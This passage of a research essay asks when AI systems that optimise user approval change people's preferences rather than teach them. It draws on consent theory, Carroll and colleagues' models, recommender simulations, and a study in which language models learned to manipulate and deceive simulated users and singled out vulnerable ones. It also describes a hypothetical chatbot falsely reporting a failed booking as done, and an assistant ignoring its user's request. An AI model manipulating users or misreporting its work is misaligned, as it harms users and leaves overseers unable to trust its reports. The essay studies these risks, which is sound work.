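It may not help to ask him whether he is glad to be a person who likes onions. This is a question about his second-order preferences, meaning his preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers using such preferences to decide between a person's earlier and later wants, but objects that they often change along with the wants. A man who would rather not have children may be content to feel that way, and if he becomes a father, he may be just as content with how he feels then.

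The test works better if the influence on a person's wants has ended by the time he answers. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man at 1 p.m. wants to spend five minutes on social media. By 1:05 he wants to stay for half an hour. At 1:31 he has logged off, and he again thinks five minutes would have been best and half an hour worst. His opinion at 1:31 is useful because the site is no longer affecting what he wants. But waiting does not help with the onion player, whose new preference remains after the blocking has ended.

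### Consent after the fact

Philosophers have discussed this problem in connection with paternalism, which means restricting someone for their own good. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) traces the idea to Gerald Dworkin, who in 1972 described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom.

In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for the sake of that person's welfare. She argues that such an act is justified by the person's actual consent, which may come before or after it. According to her critic Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter counts later consent if the person gives it explicitly or would give it if asked or told a relevant fact.

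Carter anticipated the main objection in her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974). She argued that consent is enough to justify paternalism except in certain cases, such as when someone obtains it by "warping" the person's preferences or when it rests on a logical error or missing information. The exception for warping is sensible, but it makes the test circular for influences on what people want. To know whether the onion player's approval counts, we would first have to know whether the partner warped his preferences, which is what we wanted to learn from the test.

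Gratitude is also easy to mistake for consent. Chwang discusses a case of Van De Veer's in which a gang knocks someone out, so that he misses a plane that later explodes. The victim may be very glad to have missed it and still think that the gang wronged him. Chwang takes consenting to an act to mean not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation for it. The onion player might likewise be glad that he likes onions but mind that his partner stood in his way for fifty rounds. An interviewer who asked only whether he was happy with the outcome would miss this objection.

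Chwang's main argument is that critics hold subsequent consent to a higher standard than prior consent. A mad scientist could brainwash people into agreeing afterwards to what he did, but he could also brainwash them into agreeing beforehand, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. Chwang argues that the consent is invalid in both cases because brainwashing bypasses the person's reasoning. By contrast, a pedestrian pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still use his own reasoning to decide whether he minds.

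This is a good reply to the view that consent is invalid merely because it comes late. But it also means that approval counts only if it came about in the right way, and Chwang leaves open which ways are right. He regards brainwashing as clearly wrong and normal child-rearing as clearly acceptable, but finds it hard to say what separates them. Parents and religious cults both restrict children and instil the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions. In both cases, the children may never have had an earlier opinion to compare with the later one. The onion player is harder to classify, because nobody brainwashed him but he did not reason his way to liking onions either.

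Anyone who acts on someone's future approval must also rely on a forecast, since that person may die or change his mind again. Chwang points out that on one view of morality a reasonable expectation of consent is enough, just as a surgeon is not at fault if she operates because of good but misleading evidence that the patient agreed. However, a cult leader may have excellent grounds for expecting his recruits to approve, because he can shape what they will think and so make his forecast come true.

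### People who would approve either way

The same problem arises for nudges. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) finds the standard that nudges should improve people's lives by their own judgment ambiguous, and he distinguishes several kinds of case. Some people have clear preferences, and a nudge helps satisfy them, often by making it easier for people to find their way. Others have trouble with self-control, and a nudge helps them overcome it. In the remaining cases, people would be content with the result of any of several nudges, or the nudge itself produces their later preferences.

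If someone had clear preferences before the nudge, we can compare the outcome with them. For example, someone who wanted to save for retirement but never got round to it can say whether the pension scheme did what she wanted. We have no such independent check when the nudge produced the preference.

The blog post *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a reply to Sunstein that discusses a patient called Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. Whichever way his doctor nudges him, he will be happy with his decision and believe that the alternative would have been worse. Any nudge that changes his decision therefore makes him better off by his own later judgment. According to the reply, the nudge also may not change his preferences at all. The doctor might only be directing his attention to the operation's benefits, much as Dietrich and List's cake-buyer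 changes her choice when she starts to think about health.

Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Sunstein argued in a 2019 paper that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein accept that this test cannot settle some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle these cases, although it may be impossible to compare such different lives on one scale.

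A pupil whose tutor steered her into engineering may be glad at forty to be an engineer, but she might have been equally glad to be a doctor. Her approval shows that engineering was a reasonable choice for her, but it does not justify the tutor's steering, because a tutor working for a hospital could have steered her into medicine and gotten her approval too.

People can also face choices they would regret either way. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who is thinking about writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she had not bothered. If she never wrote it, her standards would stay as they are, and she would wish she had written it. She would later endorse neither choice, so she cannot use later endorsement to choose between them.

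Another of Pettigrew's cases is a stronger challenge to this test. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, her child will be extremely likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She will probably also love that child too much to exchange them for any other, even a healthy one. She can therefore predict that she will sincerely be glad she did not wait, but this still seems a poor reason not to wait.

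Pettigrew gives the later self some of the authority but not all of it. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. Whoever decides now should consider the selves who will live with the result, and may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices. In the simplest version, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of how much each self values it. Pettigrew says this leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. That freedom is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to adopt a child, but it is a problem when someone else has created one of the selves for a purpose.

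### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model in which these disagreements are easier to compare. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning. In this framework, a system repeatedly finds itself in some situation, s, takes an action, a, and receives a reward. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events. An action can change the situation, the person or both, with probabilities:

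T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s′ and θ′ are the next situation and cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the model does not specify which one to use. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he returns to his original state. The scores are:

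| Who is judging | The system does nothing | The system influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the change | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after the change | −100 | 100 |

Before his conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and afterward he wants it always to show them. Both times, he wants his preference to hold even if his beliefs later change.

Suppose that Bob starts in his original state and the system acts three times. It can do nothing each time or influence him each time, and the totals depend on whose scores we use:

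| Whose scores count | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initial self, for every step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
| His current self at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Influence him |
| His final self, for every step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Influence him |
| A privileged self: the original Bob | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
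| A privileged self: the converted Bob | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Influence him |

Judging by the final self means relying entirely on later endorsement. Under this standard, the system should influence Bob even if it acts only once, because that one action produces a Bob who scores it at 100. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot might therefore earn high ratings by persuading its raters, such as by flattering them or hiding information.

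The current-self standard seems fairer, because each Bob judges only the step he lives through. It still recommends converting him if the system plans at least three steps ahead, since the later gains then outweigh the first Bob's loss. One possible defense of this result is that if the scores are right, Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defense assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare one self's scores with another's, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

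A critic could also say that if the original Bob truly hated the idea, he would give influence a much lower score than −100. A score of −1,000 would protect him over three steps. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example only because he starts out rejecting the theories. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would recommend keeping him one. If he then lost those beliefs, the system would convert him back over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences at the outset, when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them.

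Following someone's initial preferences can also make him miserable. The would-be poet's initial preferences favor making him a poet and keeping him one, even though once he is a poet, he scores each further step at −10.

The remaining option is to choose one self as the judge. Some philosophers have proposed an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Such an observer would presumably see through a conspiracy theory, but no real person can be in that state, so someone would have to guess the observer's verdict. If we choose one of the two real Bobs instead, we have to decide which one deserves the authority, and we can't determine that from the numbers.

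Pettigrew's weighted average depends on the same decision. If we give the converted Bob weight w, a single act of influence has a value of 100w − 100(1 − w), or 200w − 100. If the system does nothing, only the original Bob exists, and he scores that outcome at 10. Influence therefore scores higher if w is above 0.55. Pettigrew designed his method for people's own choices, and it does not require anyone to give a manipulated self that much weight. But to set w, we would already need an opinion about how the converted Bob came to exist.

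Bob's case also counts against reversibility as a test. His conversion fades as soon as the system stops influencing him, but turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even temporarily, still seems objectionable. A system that judged its actions by the preferences of his current or final self would have no reason to stop influencing him.

The other main character in the model is Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, which keeps her tired. When she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Her energetic self wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

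These numbers are identical to Bob's, and the two cases change in the same way at each step. Yet many readers would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, perhaps because they see Diana as her better self when she is energetic. Waiting for the influence to wear off does not distinguish the cases either, because Bob disapproves once he is his original self again, and Diana disapproves once she is tired again.

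The comparison proves that any rule that uses only the scores and how they change must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the right action differs between the two cases, every such rule gets at least one of them wrong. Using a different rule for each case would solve this toy problem, but a general assistant or a social media feed must handle thousands of cases that nobody has sorted in advance.

Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that the trainer should nudge Diana. They rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, because she may be right not to want to be bothered. A reader who would leave both people alone can judge both cases by the initial self's preferences without contradiction.

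Another objection is that the model leaves out something relevant. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument partly depends on this omission, but reply that it would be very hard to include everything that matters and get people to score it correctly. Their reply is a plausible prediction about real systems, but it has not been proved.

The numbers don't measure whether the person's beliefs became more accurate. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob has become less competent, while Diana need not believe anything false about exercise. This difference is not visible in θ, which combines beliefs with preferences. A designer could instead score events by what Bob would think of them if his beliefs were true, an approach that Carroll and colleagues also mention. This might settle Bob's case, but it would not settle one in which the system made him love a slot machine whose odds he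 knew perfectly well. He would have no false beliefs to correct, and many people would still object.

### Asking before as well as after

If an influence may have produced the later approval, one fix is to ask for consent beforehand. Bob would refuse, but Diana might agree if asked on an energetic day whether the trainer should nudge her the next time she was stuck on the couch. Prior consent, which their scores don't include, could therefore distinguish the two cases.

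The difficulty is how long such consent should bind a person. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If her prior consent decides what the assistant should do, it must refuse even if she now has good reasons for the order. Pettigrew raises a similar worry about requiring people to follow exactly the plan they chose. Someone who chose a plan for her whole life could never rationally act on a new preference.

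Deferring to what the person judges when thinking most clearly does not fully solve this. Chwang imagines a creature that lives in a confused state and loves its red hat. During a five-minute spell of clarity, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. It isn't obvious that this decision should override the preference it has for the rest of its life.

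The best objection to requiring prior consent is that it rules out the cases that made later endorsement attractive as a test. The nine-year-old would not have agreed to piano lessons. Adults facing an experience they cannot imagine do not know what they are agreeing to or refusing.

Another repair is to require that both the earlier and the later self judge the change beneficial. Carroll and colleagues attribute this condition to a 2022 paper by Pettigrew, who objected that people may approve of a nudge only because it manipulated them. The condition protects Bob and the onion player, since both would have refused at the start, but it allows changes that a person already hopes for. For example, Pettigrew's Giang is a very serious man who would like to value frivolity a little more, and expects to if he spends time with a light-hearted friend. Both the present and the future Giang can approve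 of that change.

But the condition also rules out any change the earlier self objected to, so the nine-year-old could veto his piano lessons. Parents and teachers could do very little if they had to meet it. The condition also has a loophole if a system applies it one step at a time. A news feed could change a reader's politics so gradually that she approved of each week's change both before and after it. Two years later, she might hold opinions that would have appalled her at the start. A designer could close the loophole by always requiring the first self's approval, but then that self could block changes that every later self would welcome.

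### Telling the person how the change came about

People sometimes approve of a change only because they do not know what caused it. The philosopher John Christman therefore looks at the history of a desire. In a 1991 article, he argued that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be able to reflect on it rationally, without self-deception or influences that interfere with her reflection.

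For an AI partner, a rough version of this test would be to show the person a record of what happened and then ask again. The onion player would learn that his partner blocked the plates whenever he went for them, and did so because this raised the score. If he felt used, his earlier approval would no longer count for much. The test would catch influences that work only while hidden. Carter's theory similarly counts consent that a person would give after learning a relevant fact.

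People may still endorse a change in their preferences after learning exactly how it happened. Bob could read a complete log of the posts the system had shown him and conclude that it had opened his eyes. The onion player could say that he'd never have discovered onions otherwise. Each would be judging the history by standards he acquired through it. Christman's requirement that nothing interfere with a person's reflection should exclude some of these answers, but to apply it we must already know which influences interfere with reflection and which improve it. Carter's problem with warping arises here too, although a record at least gives us something to argue about besides the person's word.

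A person might also demand too little of the process and forgive almost any method because she loves the result. The man who missed the plane might forgive the gang for this reason if he were unusually generous. His forgiveness may settle what the gang owes him, but it would not make knocking out travellers a good policy.

### Judging the process instead of the result

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it came about, not by who approves of it or what the person ends up valuing. Her proposed standard is the degree of self-determination in the process, which depends on how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

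She illustrates the standard with examples of people who all come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. She may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then deliberately undermined her control over what was happening to her.

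Daniel and Elsa now both love jazz, and both would presumably say they are glad of it. Asking whether they approve, or checking whether jazz is worth loving, would therefore not distinguish their cases. Ammann's standard does, and an observer can apply it while the change is still under way, without waiting for an approval that the process may be producing.

It may also explain why people judge Bob and Diana differently. The model leaves out how either of them came to interact with the AI system. Readers may assume that Diana chose to have a personal trainer and can switch it off, and that nobody asked Bob. If Diana's employer had installed the trainer and she could not turn it off, more readers might side with the tired Diana, but the scores would not change.

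Ammann acknowledges that her standard is only a starting point. In her third example, Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app at any time. But Finley did not set out to love jazz, the algorithm probably serves the company's income more than Finley's curiosity, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. This is a large gap in the standard, because recommender systems are the main reported example of worrying AI influence.

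Upbringing is also a problem for the standard. A small child does not direct her own education and usually cannot stop it, yet most of what parents and teachers do to children's values seems acceptable. Ammann plans to test her account on parenting and education. Adults, too, may sensibly commit to a process they cannot leave halfway, just as someone might agree to cross a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann accepts that demanding legitimacy will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good from several points of view, but she thinks it is riskier not to demand it.

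She also worries about the opposite failure, in which an AI system prevents people from changing in legitimate ways. A music service that learned Daniel's tastes on the night he fell asleep might never have played him jazz again.

A more basic objection is that an influence can leave a person free to stop but remove her wish to. Finley can close the app on any evening but, after a month, no longer wants to. An observer who checked only whether Finley could leave would approve of every step, and adding a check on whether Finley still wanted to leave would again rely on preferences that the app had helped to form. The best time to check is therefore early, before the person's wants have changed much. In the kitchen, that would be the first round in which the player heads for the plates and finds his partner standing in front of them.

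## Why optimizing agents may change preferences instead of teaching

A partner trained to maximize a reward may learn to teach or to block the plates, depending on what the reward measures, how far ahead it looks and how easily the person changes.

A system rewarded for people's satisfaction can raise it by improving what they get or by changing what they want, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. The designers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore ignores her request and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, and someone who looked only at her ratings would think the assistant had done well.

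Engagement has the same flaw, and a system can exploit it without any plan to change people. A video recommender in training tries out different sequences of videos. Suppose viewers who see a lot of angry political videos in their first week watch more political videos of all kinds in their fourth. Reinforcement learning gives the early choices some of the credit for the later viewing, so the recommender makes those choices more often. This can happen even if the data don't record that the viewers' tastes changed, because the system can learn how people's preferences respond as it learns any other regularity in its environment.

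The same process would also reward teaching. If a few introductory chess videos helped viewers follow whole games, and they then watched more chess, those videos would get the credit. So the process explains why a system might change preferences, but not why it would do that instead of teaching.

### How many steps it takes for influence to pay

Bob's case gives the simplest calculation. If his current self scores each step, doing nothing earns 10 every time, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. Over H steps, the totals are:

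Influence at every step: −100 + 100(H − 1)

Do nothing: 10H

| Steps counted (H) | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Compared with doing nothing, influence loses 110 in the first step and gains 90 in each later step, so its total is higher from the third step on.

If the interaction has no end and the system discounts later rewards by γ instead, influence is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and doing nothing is worth 10/(1 − γ). Influence is worth more whenever γ is above 0.55. Even a γ of 0.9, which cuts a reward ten steps away to about a third of its value, is well above this threshold.

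These figures may even overstate how much Bob's first reaction would protect him, because they are based on a system that registers his horror as −100. A recommender that counts clicks records a zero whether he scrolls past a video in disgust or out of boredom.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about horizons. It concerns a system that scores each step by the person's reward function at that step, and it rests on these assumptions:

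- The person has only two possible cognitive states, the original one and a changed one.
- There are finitely many situations, and every action has a certain result.
- The change happens only if the system takes a particular influencing action, in a situation that it can reach.
- Once changed, the person cannot change back.

Suppose that after the person's reward function changes, some policy earns a long-run average reward more than a small margin ε above what any policy can earn without the change. Then, by the theorem, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon makes the person's reward function evolve differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

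Intuitively, the agent loses reward once by influencing the person, then gains some at every later step. If it loses 1,000 units and gains 1 per step, the gains exceed the loss after about 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is, so it gives no reason to expect the problem in a system that works with each person for ten minutes.

The theorem assumes that the person cannot change back, which is a strong assumption because many changes fade. Bob returns to his original state as soon as the system stops influencing him, so the theorem does not cover him. His case shows that influence can benefit the system even without this assumption, as long as the system keeps it up.

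The theorem applies to teaching as well as to preference shift. The change in a person's state could be that she has learned a faster route to the plates. If her new knowledge raises the average reward, a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to teach her. A long horizon therefore makes lasting influence worthwhile, but the theorem doesn't determine whether that influence will be teaching or preference shift.

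### When a longer horizon removes the incentive

A designer might respond to Bob's case by making the system myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate reward. This would remove the incentive to convert him, but some harmful influence increases reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues model a service that can show a reader real news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, so a myopic system would show it, even though it leaves the reader disillusioned with the service and less engaged afterwards.

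Suppose, for illustration, that a news story earns 2 and clickbait earns 3, but clickbait disillusions the reader, so every later item earns 1. A myopic service, which considers only the next item, picks clickbait. Planning over three steps accounts for the later losses, since starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and three news stories earn 6. The best three-step plan is two news stories followed by clickbait, which earns 7, because any loss of trust after the last item falls outside the plan. A service that makes a new three-step plan before every item keeps showing news, because the clickbait is always planned for two items later.

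Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. But a longer horizon can also let a system learn other kinds of influence. A system trained on rewards over only five steps cannot learn a strategy that takes ten. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender with a longer horizon might stop promoting clickbait and learn to make people addicted instead.

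Influence can also yield more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, a system must choose one course at the start and keep to it. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third and 1 less on each step after that. Over five steps, influence earns 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over six steps, influence earns 10 and doing nothing earns 6. Influence keeps the higher total through fifteen steps, but over sixteen it earns 15 and doing nothing earns 16. A designer could prevent this influence by choosing a horizon of five or sixteen steps, but would have to know these numbers first. Other kinds of influence in the same system might still yield more reward than doing nothing at those horizons.

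### The onion player in numbers

Carroll and colleagues also model the kitchen. They describe the player's taste by a number t between 0 and 1, where 0 means that he cares only about delivering plates and 1 means that he cares only about delivering onions. The partner tries to maximize the player's own reward function:

reward = score + t for each onion he delivers + (1 − t) for each plate he delivers

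A finished soup adds 25 to the score. Carroll and colleagues assume that people come to like what they do, so each onion he delivers moves t halfway to 1, to (1 + t)/2. Starting from 0, three onions raise t to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each plate he delivers halves t, so one plate would then lower it to about 0.44.

The partner has an incentive to move him to the onions because a soup needs three onions but only one plate. If he serves a soup with t at 0, it earns 25 + 1 = 26. If the partner serves equally fast while he loads the pot, he gets 0 enjoyment from the first onion, 0.5 from the second and 0.75 from the third, so the first soup already earns 26.25. The second earns about 27.8, and later ones approach 28. The total rises because he has three chances per soup to enjoy himself instead of one, even though the team makes no more soup.

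The partner can start this process by blocking the plates until he gives up and turns to the onions. He will switch because he also cares about the score. If the team makes one fewer soup because of the blocking, the partner loses 26 points at the start. The gain over the next n soups is about 2n − 2, so the partner recovers the loss after about 14 soups.

If the reward counted only soups, this partner would have no reason to block the plates, because the player serves just as fast as the partner does. The partner gains a reason when a designer adds the player's enjoyment to the reward, which looks like a way to protect him.

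Scoring his enjoyment by his initial tastes leads to a different problem. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the player wanders into a corner of the kitchen and could easily carry an onion back. Delivering it would help the soup but also raise t to 0.5, making him more willing to do a job that earns no credit under his initial tastes. The partner would therefore have a reason to stop him from delivering even one onion.

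The example depends on the rule that people come to like what they do. Nobody estimated this rule from players, and few people would come to love a chore after doing it three times. If repetition bored the player instead, the same partner might have a reason to vary the player's work. The example shows that a reward can favour blocking if people's tastes change as the rule assumes, but it doesn't show that they do.

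### Simulated recommender systems

Researchers have also tested whether a learning system would find such a strategy by itself. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) first showed how a recommender could raise its reward by changing its users. They used causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's actions affect other variables and, through them, its reward. They then trained a recommender on a simple simulated media service with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The recommender learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' content preferences.

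Sparr (2022) explains in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* that this simulation's designers built in a known psychological effect. A 2018 study by Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing political views on social media could make people more polarized. If polarized users click more reliably, a recommender could get more clicks by first showing users things they disagree with. The simulated recommender learned to do this. Sparr's own master's thesis is weaker evidence of drift because it rewarded some agents specifically for manipulating users.

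A year after the first simulation, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much users lost, judged by their original tastes, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste and each item as a direction. An item scored high if it pointed the same way as the user's taste and below zero if it pointed the opposite way. All the users began with tastes near 130 degrees.

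At each step, a user saw a list of items and usually picked one that suited their current taste. Their taste then moved a little toward what they expected the service to offer, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose convenient preferences. The researchers also made users' choices less random for some tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes because it could predict what they would pick.

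The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize it over the whole interaction. They scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. The last of these serves as the baseline. They also trained penalized versions of both recommenders, whose reward gave equal weight to all three scores. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated interactions:

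| Recommender | Engagement (tastes at the time) | Value by initial tastes | Value by baseline tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users now chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The recommender had shifted nearly everyone's tastes into one small region and was recommending items that suited those new tastes. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Its objective covered only one step at a time and didn't reward changing tastes for later gain, so the shift was a side effect of its recommendations.

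The long-horizon recommender with the penalty did best when judged by users' initial tastes and by their baseline tastes, well ahead of either myopic recommender. Looking far ahead was therefore harmful only when the reward ignored what users used to want. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, which is fair in comparison with the myopic recommender, which got only 8% more engagement. But the long-horizon recommender without the penalty got 42% more, and a company that earns money from engagement might well choose it.

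A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so a second version of the test used a model that inferred them from past choices. Recommenders trained on this model behaved much like the earlier ones, and the model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the sum of the unpenalized recommender's three scores at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model could tell which of two recommenders was worse but still seriously underestimate the damage.

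Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setting so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting will have this property. The simulation is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but not of how often one exists. In 2022, nobody had measured how much real recommenders manipulate preferences.

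The recommender in the simulation also could not teach. The simulated users had tastes, and expectations about what the service would show them, but no skills to improve and no false beliefs about the wider world to correct. The simulation compared changing people's preferences with leaving them closer to how they were. If the recommender could also have raised engagement by making people more capable, it might have done that instead.

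### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots can win users' approval by teaching them, but also by manipulating or deceiving them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get good feedback through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

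Such targeting is hard to detect by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of missing them all. The average user would also have no reason to complain. A designer who tested whether the model taught or manipulated people in general could conclude that it taught them, even if it manipulated the people most at risk.

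An agent can deceive people without changing what they want. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, the booking fails, and the chatbot says it worked. The user may give a thumbs up because she still wants the flight and believes she has it. Her preferences are the same, but her beliefs are less accurate, which makes her less competent. A system trained on people's reports can therefore do well by giving them what they want, changing what they want, or misleading them about what they got. Misleading them may be the easiest of the three when they cannot check.

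As in the recommender studies, the users were simulated. A simulated user who always rewards flattery, for example, would make flattery easier to learn than real people would, some of whom find it irritating.

### When it pays to leave people unable to manage alone

A system may also have a reason not to teach even if teaching requires no resources. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) analyses a policymaker who repeatedly influences a person with a cognitive bias, a persistent error in how she judges her situation. In each round, the policymaker can do nothing, nudge her by changing how the situation looks to her, or boost her. The boost requires no resources, always works and permanently removes the bias. Afterwards, she chooses correctly by her own standards, and nudges no longer affect her.

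If the policymaker and the person nearly always want the same thing, a boost serves both as well as anything can. But Hertwig and Ryall prove that the policymaker never boosts if the two agree in one kind of situation and disagree in another, and nudges work in both. A nudge gets the same result as a boost when they agree, and it gets the policymaker's preferred result when they disagree, whereas a boosted person would get her own. The policymaker therefore keeps nudging to preserve the ability to nudge later, even in rounds where a boost would suit both equally well.

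One of their examples concerns an elderly man whose symptoms indicate either colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, or colon cancer. Only 5% of patients with these symptoms have cancer, and a test identifies the right disease 90% of the time. He dislikes conventional medicine and would accept it only for cancer. Because cancer is rare, only 32% of patients who test positive for it actually have it, so by his own standards he should choose natural treatment whatever the result. But he ignores how rare cancer is and follows the test result.

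The policymaker wants conventional treatment for colitis, because it often works, and natural treatment for cancer in old people, because conventional treatment is expensive and barely prolongs their lives. The man and the policymaker therefore agree when the test indicates cancer and disagree when it indicates colitis. Without any intervention, the man chooses the treatment that suits him 90% of the time. A boost would raise this to 95%, while nudging him after every test would lower it to 10%.

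The policymaker might boost if nudges failed in the situation where the two agree, because a boost would then be the only way to get the choice they both want. Hertwig and Ryall give the condition:

δ ≤ A / C

Here δ is the weight the policymaker gives to the next round compared with this one, much like γ in reinforcement learning. A is what the policymaker gains from getting the preferred choice when they agree, multiplied by how often that situation arises, and C is the same product for when they disagree. For the elderly man, A/C is about 0.02, because the test points to cancer only 14% of the time and the policymaker cares little about the choice when it does. The model assumes δ is at least 0.5, so the policymaker never boosts him.

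A more patient policymaker has less reason to teach here. Stone and Kraus's can-collecting robots shared a reward, so a longer future usually gave the teacher more time to benefit from a better-informed partner. When the policymaker's and the person's interests sometimes conflict, a longer future also brings more occasions when the person's competence would be inconvenient for the policymaker.

Making the policymaker accountable helps only partly. In another version, the policymaker serves three rounds and earns a bonus if the person's results are good enough by the end. The policymaker still never boosts in the first round. Boosting becomes worthwhile later if bad results have put the bonus at risk, the bonus is large enough, and a boost can still save it. If the person happens to do well despite the nudges, the policymaker keeps nudging.

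Good intentions don't guarantee boosting either. Hertwig and Ryall show that for every harmful nudge a selfish policymaker would choose, some bias would lead a well-meaning policymaker to choose the same one. A policymaker who shares the person's bias would do nothing, since the person's choices would look right.

The nudges in this model exploit a bias without changing what the person wants, so the model explains why a policymaker might withhold teaching but not why they would change preferences. It also assumes that the person never learns from experience that something is wrong. But the assumption that boosts are free strengthens the main result, because real teaching takes time and money, which gives the policymaker another reason to avoid it.

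The same reasoning could apply to an AI shopping assistant whose reward is the shop's profit. It could teach a customer to compare prices by weight, which would help them both whenever the shop's own brand is the best value. But she would also notice when another brand is better value. The assistant may therefore earn more reward by recommending the right product whenever their interests align and never explaining how to find it.

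### Comparing the two costs

Teaching and preference shift are both investments. Either one pays when:

chance of success × gain per step × number of steps it lasts > cost of bringing it about

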